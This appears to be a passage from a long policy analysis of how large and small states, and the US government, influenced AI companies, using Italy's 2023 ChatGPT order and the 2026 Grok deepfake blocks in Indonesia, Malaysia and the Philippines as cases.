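The example assumes that a company escapes the penalty by leaving. This is roughly right for a company with no assets in the country. A company with offices and bank accounts there may still have to pay for what it did before it left, so a large fine can matter more than the local profit. The example also assumes that the state will carry out its threat, which Gal doubts.

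### Japan's unanswered questions

X left written questions from Japan's Cabinet Office unanswered for at least a week, even though Japan is one of its biggest markets. Market size alone was therefore not enough to get a quick response. The AI Promotion Act has no penalties, which puts this case in the last row of the table, so X could ignore the request without having to weigh the value of the Japanese market.

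A large market does not give a regulator leverage unless the regulator also has legal power. Britain is a minor market for X by revenue, but Ofcom could back its own deadline that month with the threat of a fine based on X's worldwide revenue.

One slow reply is weak evidence. X was dealing with many authorities at once, and a week isn't long. X also restricted Grok for all users during that week, so people in Japan got the change whether or not X answered the Cabinet Office. Japan also has criminal and privacy laws that do carry penalties, so the weakness of the law the Cabinet Office chose doesn't necessarily mean the Japanese state as a whole is weak.

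Defenders of the view can reply that Bradford's conditions include regulatory capacity as well as market size. Siegmann and Anderljung count the ability to punish companies that don't comply as part of that capacity. A "large" regulator therefore needs both a large market and strong powers.

This seems right, but it changes which states count as large. Japan no longer does, at least when it acts under its AI law. Ireland does despite its small market, because its Data Protection Commission is X's lead privacy authority for the EU and can impose fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The view could also become impossible to refute if "large" comes to mean any regulator that got its way. A fair test requires assessing a regulator's market and powers before looking at the result.

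### When small states copy the rules

A small state can follow a large one by adopting its laws as well as by waiting for its cases. Gal calls the attraction of adopting the laws the "follower push". The small state saves the cost of writing its own law, and the adopted one comes with years of court decisions and commentary. Foreign companies already know the rules, which makes the country easier to trade with.

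But the law may not suit the country. Gal warned her Barbadian audience that the turnover thresholds in European merger law might be too high for Barbadian firms. The DSA would raise the same difficulty, because its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. If a country of 10 million people copied that number, those duties would apply to no platform there. The country could easily lower the threshold, but it would find it much harder to supply the investigators, technical experts and courts that a law like the DSA relies on.

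*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that several scholars critical of the Brussels effect argue that EU-style rules can fit Global Majority countries badly, because their social norms, economies and capacity to enforce are different. The paper uses "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which is not binding, departs from the EU's classification of risks for similar reasons. It has separate categories for environmental harm and for threats to African values.

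Writing a domestic law doesn't solve the enforcement problem either. Okolo and Raji note that critics of Kenya's 2023 bill on robotics and AI said it lacked effective means of enforcement.

In the worked example, a small state can copy the large state's fine of 300 by passing a law. But if it has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of collecting, the expected penalty is 3. So the spread of EU-style laws is poor evidence that enforcement has spread with them. Siegmann and Anderljung describe an earlier case in which more than a dozen countries adopted rules modelled on the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, although the directive had led to little litigation even in the EU.

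### What the view predicts

If large regulators decide and small states follow, small states should mostly act later. Waiting saves them the cost of an investigation, and the company may already have built the fix they want. The Grok case only partly fits this pattern. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot about two weeks before the European Commission opened formal proceedings, but they weren't the first to act, since Ofcom had already written to X.

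If the view is right, small states will also tend to ask for less. They will request changes within their own borders, or protections the company already provides elsewhere, and drop demands that would require it to build something new. What they obtain will then closely match what a larger regulator has already won. The strongest evidence against the view would be a case where a small state acted first, won a change that no large regulator had asked for, and its pressure led the company to extend the change to everyone.

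## The view that a small state can start or steer the chain

Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT comes close to being a case of a small state starting or steering the chain. Italy counts as small here, despite its size, because its users almost certainly brought in only a minor share of ChatGPT's revenue. Its data protection authority apparently acted before any larger regulator did, and ChatGPT's American maker, OpenAI, then changed the service for people well beyond Italy.

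Small states have little money to withhold, so the case for their influence rests on what they can set in motion, and partly on how fast they can act. Gal's point that an investigation costs about the same in any country applies much less to a block, because a ministry can block first and investigate later, and adding an address to an existing blocklist costs very little. Blocking is routine in Indonesia, where the ministry that blocked Grok also blocked 2,737,962 pieces of online content in 2025, about three-quarters of them related to gambling, according to *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026) from Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency. When the Philippines blocked Grok, customers of one internet provider saw the kind of error page used for unregistered cryptocurrency exchanges, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok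 AI* (2026).

A block also attracts more news coverage than a letter to the company, and regulators elsewhere then have to explain why the product is still available in their own countries. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) quotes Chew Han Ei, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, as saying that access to a tool "becomes a legitimate policy question" when safeguards aren't credible.

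A block can also serve as a precedent. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, defended his country's block by noting that Indonesia had also blocked Grok and that Britain was looking into it (Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026)). This suggests that the second government to act needs to give less justification, though it doesn't prove that Indonesia's block caused Malaysia's.

How quickly a state can act probably depends more on its law than on its size. A large state that let one official order a block could act just as quickly as a small one. But a small state that can't expect to collect a large fine has more reason to use a block.

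### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed people the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about this in the press and opened an inquiry. On 30 March its president, using an urgency procedure that let him act alone, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

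The order went well beyond the bug. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision in the case, lists the grounds:

- OpenAI had not properly informed users, or the other people whose data it had collected, about what it was doing with the data.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
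- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI meant the service for people over 13.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, while telling the Garante that it was willing to cooperate. The withdrawal is what Gal expects of a large company that gets an unwelcome order from a small state, and it cost OpenAI little, since the company had been selling ChatGPT subscriptions for only two months. But OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and in letters over the next two days the company asked the authority to lift the order.

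The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data, and show users a link to it before they registered. It had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and choose either consent or "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that requires a company to weigh its own interests against people's rights. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and have false information corrected or erased, and it had to ask users their age. The other two conditions, a plan for real age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

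On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and the Garante let ChatGPT return.

Most of OpenAI's changes took little work. It published a privacy policy on training, added links and forms, chose legitimate interest as its legal basis, and asked new users for their date of birth. It didn't find a way to correct false statements about people, but told the Garante that it was still researching this and that people could send requests in the meantime. The order allowed erasure where correction was technically impossible, so even the hardest condition had an easier alternative.

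### What reached people outside Italy

Several of the Garante's conditions required OpenAI to offer the new tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could decide how far beyond Italy to extend them.

OpenAI offered the form for objecting and requesting erasure to users across Europe. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* also describes a new form that let EU citizens refuse the use of their data for training. The privacy policy and the links to it were on OpenAI's ordinary website. How widely the age check applied is less clear, because the Garante had required it only for Italy and didn't record whether OpenAI introduced it elsewhere. The media campaign ran only in Italy.

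OpenAI's changes went further than a geoblock but were not a firm-wide fix. The main new right, the right to object, applied only in Europe, as the GDPR does. Americans got a better explanation of how OpenAI used personal data, but apparently not the same right.

Other authorities began to act within days. Canada's privacy commissioner announced an investigation of OpenAI on 4 April, after a complaint. Spain's data protection authority opened a preliminary inquiry on 13 April. The same day, the European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's national authorities coordinate, discussed Italy's action and set up a taskforce on ChatGPT.

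### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT came back. In May 2023, as part of its media campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took out newspaper advertisements, and proposed an educational video. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand. Age verification caused less friction. In September OpenAI said it would use an outside company, Yoti, which can estimate a person's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years.

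On 26 January 2024 the Garante notified OpenAI of the violations it suspected. On 2 November it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had not notified it of the data breach, had not identified a legal basis before training on personal data, had not been transparent, had not checked ages, and had not run the campaign required in 2023.

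OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled all of it because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it imposed the fine.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU answers to one lead authority for data processing that affects several member states. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante's notification, Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment and so became the lead authority.

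The Garante had already sent Ireland its files on continuing violations, but argued that it could still punish those that were over by that date. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board that a case can move to a new lead authority until the old one has made its final decision. It held that the Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully but should have handed them over in February 2024, as other national authorities did with their files on OpenAI. The court also thought the distinction between finished and continuing violations was unworkable, because a judge would have to examine the violations before knowing which authority could rule on them.

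The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga emphasise this in an analysis described in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final action of its kind under the GDPR. Its author had questioned the size of the fine but found the violations difficult to dispute. No appeal by the Garante was known as of early December 2026.

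The judgment overturned Italy's fine but didn't affect the emergency order that took ChatGPT offline in 2023. The court mentioned urgent provisional measures as one of the exceptions that let an authority other than the lead authority act. The GDPR limits these measures to the authority's own territory and to three months. A small EU state can therefore still start a case quickly, but it usually can't finish one against a company established elsewhere in the EU.

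Italy's response to AI deepfakes fits this. X already had an Irish establishment when the scandal broke. The Garante (2026) issued a formal warning about services such as Grok, ChatGPT and the nudification app Clothoff, but addressed it to their users rather than to the companies.

### Why three Asian governments blocked Grok

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had no lead authority to defer to.

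Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. It first wrote to X two days before Ofcom did. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report bad content, but the regulator wanted X to address the risks in the tool's design. On 11 January it blocked Grok, citing section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). Fahmi said that he had given the instruction himself after reading the regulator's report. A commentary by RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes Malaysia as following suit within a day of Indonesia's block, but Malaysia's regulator had begun its own case about a week earlier.

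According to Digital Policy Alert, Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires online services to ensure their systems don't contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content. As the rule is worded, the ministry did not have to prove that X intended the harm or had assessed its risks badly.

The Philippine government acted last, announcing its block on 15 January, hours after X had publicised its new restrictions. Renato Paraiso, the acting head of the country's cybercrime centre, responded that "We cannot make decisions based on announcements" (AFP's *Philippines says plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026)). The next day the communications technology department invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act and asked the telecommunications regulator to block Grok within 24 hours, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok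 AI over public safety risks* (2026).

That block cut off Grok's website and app, but BitPinas found that people could still reach Grok through X, although some had trouble connecting in X's mobile app.

### Why access came back

The three governments seem to have wanted different kinds of assurance from the company, which explains much of the difference in dates.

The Philippine department had asked for "concrete, enforceable actions", but by 19 January, three days into the block, it was already saying that xAI had dealt with the immediate problem. It lifted the block on 21 January after what it called a technical assessment by several agencies. Paraiso said officials had checked the safeguards and were satisfied. But the department based its conclusion on "information provided by xAI", according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026),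 and it published no test results with the announcement. Two days later, Daily Tribune's *Malaysia lifts Grok ban* (2026) still raised the question of whether the department would verify that xAI had done what it promised.

Malaysia wanted a meeting with X. On 16 January, after X's announcement, Fahmi said that his officials had found several ways to misuse Grok that still worked, so Malaysia did test the product, at least informally (Bernama's *MCMC-X MEETING SCHEDULED FOR JAN 21* (2026)). X's regional representatives met the minister for about an hour on 21 January, and the regulator restored access two days later. The regulator cited what Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) describes as X's "explanations and initial confirmation", but didn't say whether anyone had retested the weaknesses found the week before. Malaysia had also appointed lawyers to start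 legal proceedings, but it never specified what these would involve (The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026)).

Indonesia kept its block longest and wanted the commitment in writing. It restored access on 1 February, after X sent the minister a formal letter. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of supervising online services, called the letter the basis for an evaluation and "not the end of the monitoring process" (Carmona, 2026, *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*). The ministry reopened the service before it had finished verifying X's claims, and it could block Grok again.

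### Whether they won anything new

X announced its restrictions on 14 January, before access returned. The table compares them with what each government said the company had promised.

| Country | Promise | What goes beyond the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Remove the image-editing features used for deepfakes; exclude all pornography | The exclusion of all pornography, which on its face includes pictures of invented people |
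| Malaysia | No editing of images or videos into obscene material | Video |
| Indonesia | Better technical protection, restrictions on some features, stricter internal enforcement, procedures for handling incidents | The incident procedures, and possibly some of the restrictions |

The Philippine promise looks the most substantial, but much of it may have been a geoblock that X had already announced for everyone. The country's cybercrime centre said that xAI would modify Grok specifically for the Philippines (NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X's AI Chatbot Grok* (2026)). X had earlier said that it would block pictures of real people in underwear wherever they were illegal. *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*, from the Manila student newspaper FEU Advocate, lists corrective steps that closely match X's global announcement.

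The Malaysian addition is hard to assess because the only account comes from the minister. In Bernama's *X Tightens Controls On Grok, Disables Generation Of Explicit Content* (2026), Fahmi relays what X's representatives told him, and he may have been describing existing restrictions in broader terms than X would have used. Earlier that day, according to the Malay Mail (2026), he had credited X with responding to feedback from "multiple countries and governments", which isn't how a minister would usually describe a concession his own country had won.

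This comparison is a little unfair to Indonesia and Malaysia. They blocked Grok before 14 January, so the announcement could be partly due to them. Malaysia had been demanding technical safeguards since 3 January, while X was still offering it a reporting button. X eventually announced technical safeguards, but India, France and Britain were pressing it in the same days, so we can't tell from this match whose pressure counted. The Philippines is the clearer case because it acted after the announcement and says it won a change for the Philippines alone.

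There is no proof that any of the three won a worldwide change that X had not already announced. They may have won more at home, where X only had to add them to a geoblock it was already building. A national block is a very clear way for a government to request that.

### Ireland as host state

Ireland has about five million people. It has special power over X and OpenAI only because they put their European offices there, which makes it their lead authority under the GDPR.

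Ireland's power is very different from Indonesia's. Ireland doesn't need to threaten X with the loss of the Irish market, because its decisions can affect how X handles personal data across the EU. It also doesn't need to act first. It opened its Grok inquiry on 16 February, after all three Asian blocks had ended, so it can hardly have started the chain, but it could still steer how the European part ends.

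The power also depends on where the company chooses to set up, and the Rome judgment shows how much that choice can matter. A company under investigation by several national authorities can set up in one member state, and the pending cases then move there. OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before Italy's order, so it can't have been responding to the order. Even so, Italy lost its case, and Ireland became responsible for a company that another country had challenged first.

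A host state may be reluctant to use this power because it could lose the company's jobs and taxes. The GDPR partly protects against this by letting the other authorities take part in the lead authority's decisions, and act themselves if it declines to take up a case.

Ireland shares the Grok case with the European Commission. When the Commission opened its investigation of Grok, it also extended one begun in 2023 into the systems that choose which posts people see on X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Once the Commission opens formal proceedings under the DSA, Ireland's media regulator can no longer pursue the same suspected breaches. Ireland's Data Protection Commission keeps its separate powers under the GDPR. So Ireland could order X to change how Grok uses personal data, but the European Commission decides whether X managed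 the product's risks properly.

### Whether Italy and Ireland borrow the EU's weight

Someone who believes that only large markets have leverage could accept this account of Italy and Ireland but object that neither acted as a small state. The Garante was enforcing an EU law. OpenAI could expect authorities in the other member states to raise the same complaints under the same rules, and it offered its new form to Europeans, not just Italians. On this reading, OpenAI gave way to the EU, even though the demand came from Italy.

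The objection is correct for Ireland. Ireland's leverage comes from EU law, and without that law it would be a very small market where some companies have offices.

This is only partly right for Italy. The EU's weight helps to explain why OpenAI came back when it had so little Italian revenue to lose. It doesn't explain why the demand came in March 2023, or why it concerned training data and children as well as a bug. Every other data protection authority in the EU had the same law and access to the same news reports, but only the Garante used its emergency powers. If it had waited, OpenAI might have faced these demands months later, or different ones.

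The three Asian blocks offer a rough comparison, since those governments had no union behind them. They obtained general assurances, mostly about restrictions that already existed. Italy obtained specific changes with deadlines, and OpenAI extended some of them to the rest of Europe. This fits the objection well, but the companies also behaved differently. OpenAI was seeking to cooperate within days, while xAI was sending journalists the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". Italy's demands, such as a form or a link, were also much easier to specify and check than a demand to stop making obscene pictures.

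Italy could use the EU's influence over OpenAI only temporarily. Under the same EU law that led OpenAI to take the Garante seriously in 2023, the case passed to Ireland in 2024.

### What a promise is worth

The other objection applies mainly to Asia. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks within weeks, before publishing any evidence that the safeguards worked. Reuters reporters still got sexualised pictures out of Grok after X announced its restrictions. Their results may not apply to a version modified for Manila, but they are a good reason not to rely on the company's assurances.

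Supporters can reply that the blocks were never meant to be final. A block reduces the harm immediately, for as long as it is in force, whereas Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision after nine months. A written promise also gives the authority something definite to hold the company to. And a government that has blocked a product once can do so again in a day, so it can let the product back without being certain about the safeguards.

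This last reply is the strongest, but it holds only if the government keeps testing the product and is willing to block it again. Indonesia said it would do both. As far as is publicly known, none of the three has restored its block, despite later reports that people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes. Perhaps the local versions improved, or the governments stopped checking. If X believes the governments stopped checking, the threat of another block would deter it much less than it did in January.

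Italy did more to enforce OpenAI's promise. The Garante set dates, required OpenAI to report on each condition, rejected the media campaign when it fell short, and later took that failure into account when setting the fine. A court eventually annulled the fine, but by then OpenAI had been offering Europeans the objection form for almost three years.

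## The view that the company and its home government decide

A company that refuses a foreign regulator may lose one market, but refusing the authorities at home is more dangerous because they can reach its staff, its servers and most of its money. On this view, the foreign blocks and investigations of January 2026 mattered less than they seemed to, because X changed Grok when the change suited the company or when the pressure came from people it couldn't safely ignore, most of whom were in the United States.

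### Where the company's money and assets are

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June share sale, reports that substantially all the company's long-lived assets, such as data centres, are in the United States. US federal agencies provided about a fifth of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $3.7 billion. That is more than the $3.2 billion from the whole segment that includes X and Grok.

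SpaceX didn't buy xAI until February, so this dependence didn't apply directly to xAI during the scandal. But Musk controlled both companies, and xAI was also winning federal business. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

Investors have limited influence. Musk was due to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the share sale, so other shareholders can sell but can't overrule him. SOC Investment Group complained to the US markets regulator that SpaceX had left out important details about xAI, including the departure of its co-founders. By then the company had raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

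SpaceX also kept a product it knew to be risky. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quotes SpaceX's warning to investors in May that Grok's "Spicy Mode" brought a risk of "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". A company that only wanted to avoid legal trouble would have removed the mode.

The main evidence against this part of the view comes from Brazil. In August 2024, during its dispute with X, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. SpaceX didn't own X at the time, and only Musk linked the two companies. X later complied. SpaceX now owns X as well as Starlink and earned $5.7 billion outside the United States in 2025, so the merger has given foreign authorities more to threaten.

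### What American authorities did about Grok

On 14 January, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into whether X and xAI had broken the law by enabling the spread of nonconsensual sexual images, as The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk's AI company after avalanche of complaints* (2026) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom called for an investigation the same day, according to Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes*.

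The order of events that day favours the view. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) is timestamped 5:50 pm UTC. X announced its main restrictions at 10:56 pm UTC, according to the time encoded in the post's identifier, which was at least five hours after California's announcement.

In five hours, X could have written a post or brought forward a launch, but it probably couldn't have designed and tested restrictions for every version of Grok. The companies say their first restrictions dated from 8 January. California may have affected when X announced the wider fix, but it can't have started the work. Eight US senators had also written to X and other AI companies on 13 January, asking about "bikini" and "non-nude" images made without consent, according to National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026).

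American pressure continued after the fix. On 16 January Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that usually precedes a lawsuit. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) says the company's practices violate California's civil laws, and states that creating or distributing child sexual abuse material is a crime.

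The 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI a week later were a bipartisan group, as the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026) emphasises. They argued that xAI had deliberately built explicit content into Grok, as "a feature, not a bug" (Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). WisPolitics lists what they wanted xAI to explain:

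- how it would make Grok incapable of producing intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material
- how it would eliminate the images Grok had already made
- what it would do about the users who had made them
- how it would let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content

The last point went beyond X's announcement, but the letter as a whole is poor evidence that the states caused the fix. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, xAI's measures already appeared to have reduced the volume of such images. The attorneys general wanted assurance that the measures worked and would last.

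The American lawsuits came too late to have prompted the January restrictions. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January over sexualised pictures of her. The first proposed class action followed on 23 January. Plaintiffs in the two class actions seek punitive damages and the surrender of profits, so losing could cost SpaceX much more than compensation. X's lawyers could probably have predicted such claims early in January, and the risk may have influenced the company before anyone sued. That influence is hard to test because companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice.

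### Pressure on Apple and Google

Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in every country at once, which no foreign regulator can do. On 9 January, Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Ed Markey asked both companies to remove X and Grok for breaking store rules on illegal content and the sexual exploitation of children. A campaign called Get Grok Gone sent similar letters on 15 January, arguing that X's new restrictions were inadequate.

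Neither Apple nor Google is publicly known to have removed the Grok or X app. They may still have had some influence, since an app store can privately warn a developer or reject an update. Removing the apps would have left the Grok and X websites running. If Apple or Google did press xAI before 14 January, that would support the view that companies at home matter more than regulators abroad, but the publicly known timing gives no evidence that they did.

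### How SpaceX priced the legal risk

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), a French technology report, says SpaceX put the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million. The figure seems to come from SpaceX's prospectus, which reports that the company had set aside $530 million at the end of 2025. But that sum covered all the legal losses that SpaceX considered probable and could estimate, and the prospectus gives no separate amount for Grok.

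Grok's share of the total may be small. A jury verdict over a patent used in two old Twitter video apps came to $172 million with interest, which would be about a third of the total if SpaceX included it. The Grok lawsuits in the prospectus all began after the end of 2025. Accounting rules could have allowed SpaceX to include them because users were already making the images in December, but SpaceX doesn't say that it did.

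The reserve has since shrunk from $399 million at the end of March to $354 million in the company's first quarterly report as a listed company, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) connects the company's legal costs to privacy and patent disputes as well as to Grok's deepfakes. If SpaceX had come to expect large losses from Grok, the reserve would probably have grown, but it might also have fallen because SpaceX paid to end other cases.

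So the prospectus doesn't include an estimate of what Grok could cost SpaceX. For cases outside the reserve, SpaceX writes that it can't estimate the possible loss. A DSA fine of 6 percent of turnover would be about $1.1 billion if the European Commission counted all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

The three Grok lawsuits that SpaceX describes in the notes to its accounts are all American, which partly supports the view. But The Star reported that SpaceX also warned investors that inquiries into the images could make it lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't show that SpaceX expected to lose a market.

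### How Washington can push back

The federal government can also penalize foreign countries that attempt enforcement. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, President Donald Trump said he would consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that targeted American companies. His administration has since used several kinds of pressure.

#### Tariffs

On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large digital companies. Canada announced two days later that it would drop the tax. The government clearly changed course, but the dispute was over a tax rather than an investigation.

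The European Commission delayed decisions on X and Google but still fined both companies. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission had put off its decision on X while it sought a trade deal with Washington. According to Reuters, the Commission held back a fine on Google in September while it waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. It fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, and X in December.

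Brazil's Supreme Court did not give in to American pressure. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and the court's orders to American social media companies. The United States also imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had blocked X. The court convicted Bolsonaro in September, and the United States backed down in December and lifted the sanctions on Moraes. Weeks later, Brazilian authorities gave xAI 30 days to stop the fake sexual images.

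#### Visas and threats of sanctions

In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, who had overseen the DSA as a European commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The following month the Center published its estimate of Grok's output, and the Commission opened its case. If the bans were meant to discourage such work, they failed in this case, although officials may have become more cautious in ways that nobody can see.

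The threat to Britain was less official. After Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked on 9 January for "all options" against X, Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for sanctions on Britain if it banned the platform, though she had no power to impose them herself. Ofcom opened its investigation anyway. The threat does little to explain why Britain didn't ban X, because Ofcom couldn't have blocked it quickly even without the threat.

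Britain did retreat in another dispute. Early in 2025 it ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups worldwide. American officials objected, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order covering only British users. If so, American pressure led Britain to drop its worldwide demand but not to stop seeking access to British users' backups.

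#### Warnings to American companies

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies. He warned that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy a foreign government could violate American law. He also worried that companies might apply foreign rules to Americans just to simplify compliance.

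An FTC penalty for filtering Americans could lead the company to abandon the firm-wide fix. In the earlier worked example, the company filtered everywhere because that cost 5, while keeping two versions cost 8. If the FTC adds an expected penalty of 4 for filtering Americans, filtering everywhere costs 9, so the company uses a geoblock instead.

Pressure at home can also lead the company to filter everywhere. When the feature earned 40 in the rest of the world, the company chose the geoblock. But if almost all of that 40 comes from Americans, and California adds an expected penalty of 35 for leaving the feature on, keeping two versions costs 43 and filtering everywhere becomes cheaper.

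Ferguson wrote his letter to companies, and no foreign regulator is publicly known to have dropped a case because of it. A regulator could win its case at home without getting the worldwide change it might otherwise have got.

#### Trade agreements

Threats from a company's home government can lead other countries to make commitments in trade agreements. In its agreement with the United States, signed on 26 October 2025, Malaysia agreed not to discriminate against American digital services or impose digital taxes that single out American companies. Indonesia had promised in July 2025 to remove barriers to digital trade, including by giving companies certainty about moving personal data to the United States. It signed a full agreement in February 2026.

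Both countries blocked Grok despite these promises, Malaysia eleven weeks after signing. Malaysia's agreement apparently had not yet entered into force, and a ban on discrimination might not have prevented the block anyway, because Malaysia could argue that it would have blocked any chatbot that produced such images, Malaysian or American. A clause like this would be a bigger obstacle if a government acted against an American product but not a local rival with the same fault.

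The blocks were short, and Indonesia restored access less than three weeks before signing its agreement. This fits the idea that trade talks encouraged leniency, but it also fits the ministries' explanation that X had made promises. Neither government is publicly known to have linked Grok to trade. The tariff threat behind the agreements weakened on 20 February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not impose tariffs under the emergency law he had relied on.

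### What the pressure achieved

Canada dropped a tax, Britain narrowed an order, and the Commission delayed decisions but eventually made them. Brazil's Supreme Court did not give way. These cases are too few and too different to establish a rule, but elected governments seem to have yielded more than courts. This makes sense because judges, unlike ministers, don't usually have to consider car exports.

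Grok's regulators differ in the same way. An Indonesian ministry blocked Grok, so Washington could seek to change that decision in trade talks. Ofcom and Ireland's Data Protection Commission are legally independent of their governments. The European Commission is more exposed to trade pressure than either, because it both enforces the DSA and negotiates the EU's trade agreements.

No authority is publicly known to have dropped a Grok case because of American pressure. The Commission's case is the one that such pressure has most plausibly slowed. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face "intense pressure" from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA. In its earlier case against X, the Commission took about seven months to issue preliminary findings, from December 2023 to July 2024, before Trump returned to office. In the Grok case, it had issued none after ten months.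 But the earlier findings covered only the simpler parts of that investigation, such as blue checkmarks, so the difference may have nothing to do with American pressure.

### Whether the home government is one actor

Federal officials objected to foreign rules for American platforms while California investigated one of those platforms and 35 attorneys general wrote to its owner. The attorneys general of Connecticut and North Carolina, both Democrats, and of Utah and Pennsylvania, both Republicans, led the group. So the company's home government had no single position on Grok for it to follow.

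The federal government wasn't consistent either. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms, at the victim's request, to remove intimate images posted without consent. That December he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, but his proposal for a federal law to override them exempted those on child safety.

These positions can be reconciled because federal officials mostly objected to foreign governments regulating what Americans say, and few defended digitally undressing people without their consent. American law already treated much of this conduct as illegal. X could therefore restrict Grok for everyone without giving Ferguson much reason to complain, but it would have found a European rule on hate speech harder to apply to Americans.

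Counting American states as part of the home government improves the view but also makes it harder to disprove. If a fix follows action by California, supporters can credit the home government, and if a foreign case slows down, they can credit Washington. A fair test has to separate the states' influence over the product from Washington's influence over foreign regulators, because the first could turn out to be stronger.

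### Orders that bind X anyway

American objections haven't kept X out of foreign courts. The Commission addressed its €120 million fine to Musk, xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company. They challenged it in the EU's General Court in February 2026, which suggests they thought it could cost them money. An Amsterdam court has issued an order over Grok, and investigating judges in Paris can act without Musk's cooperation.

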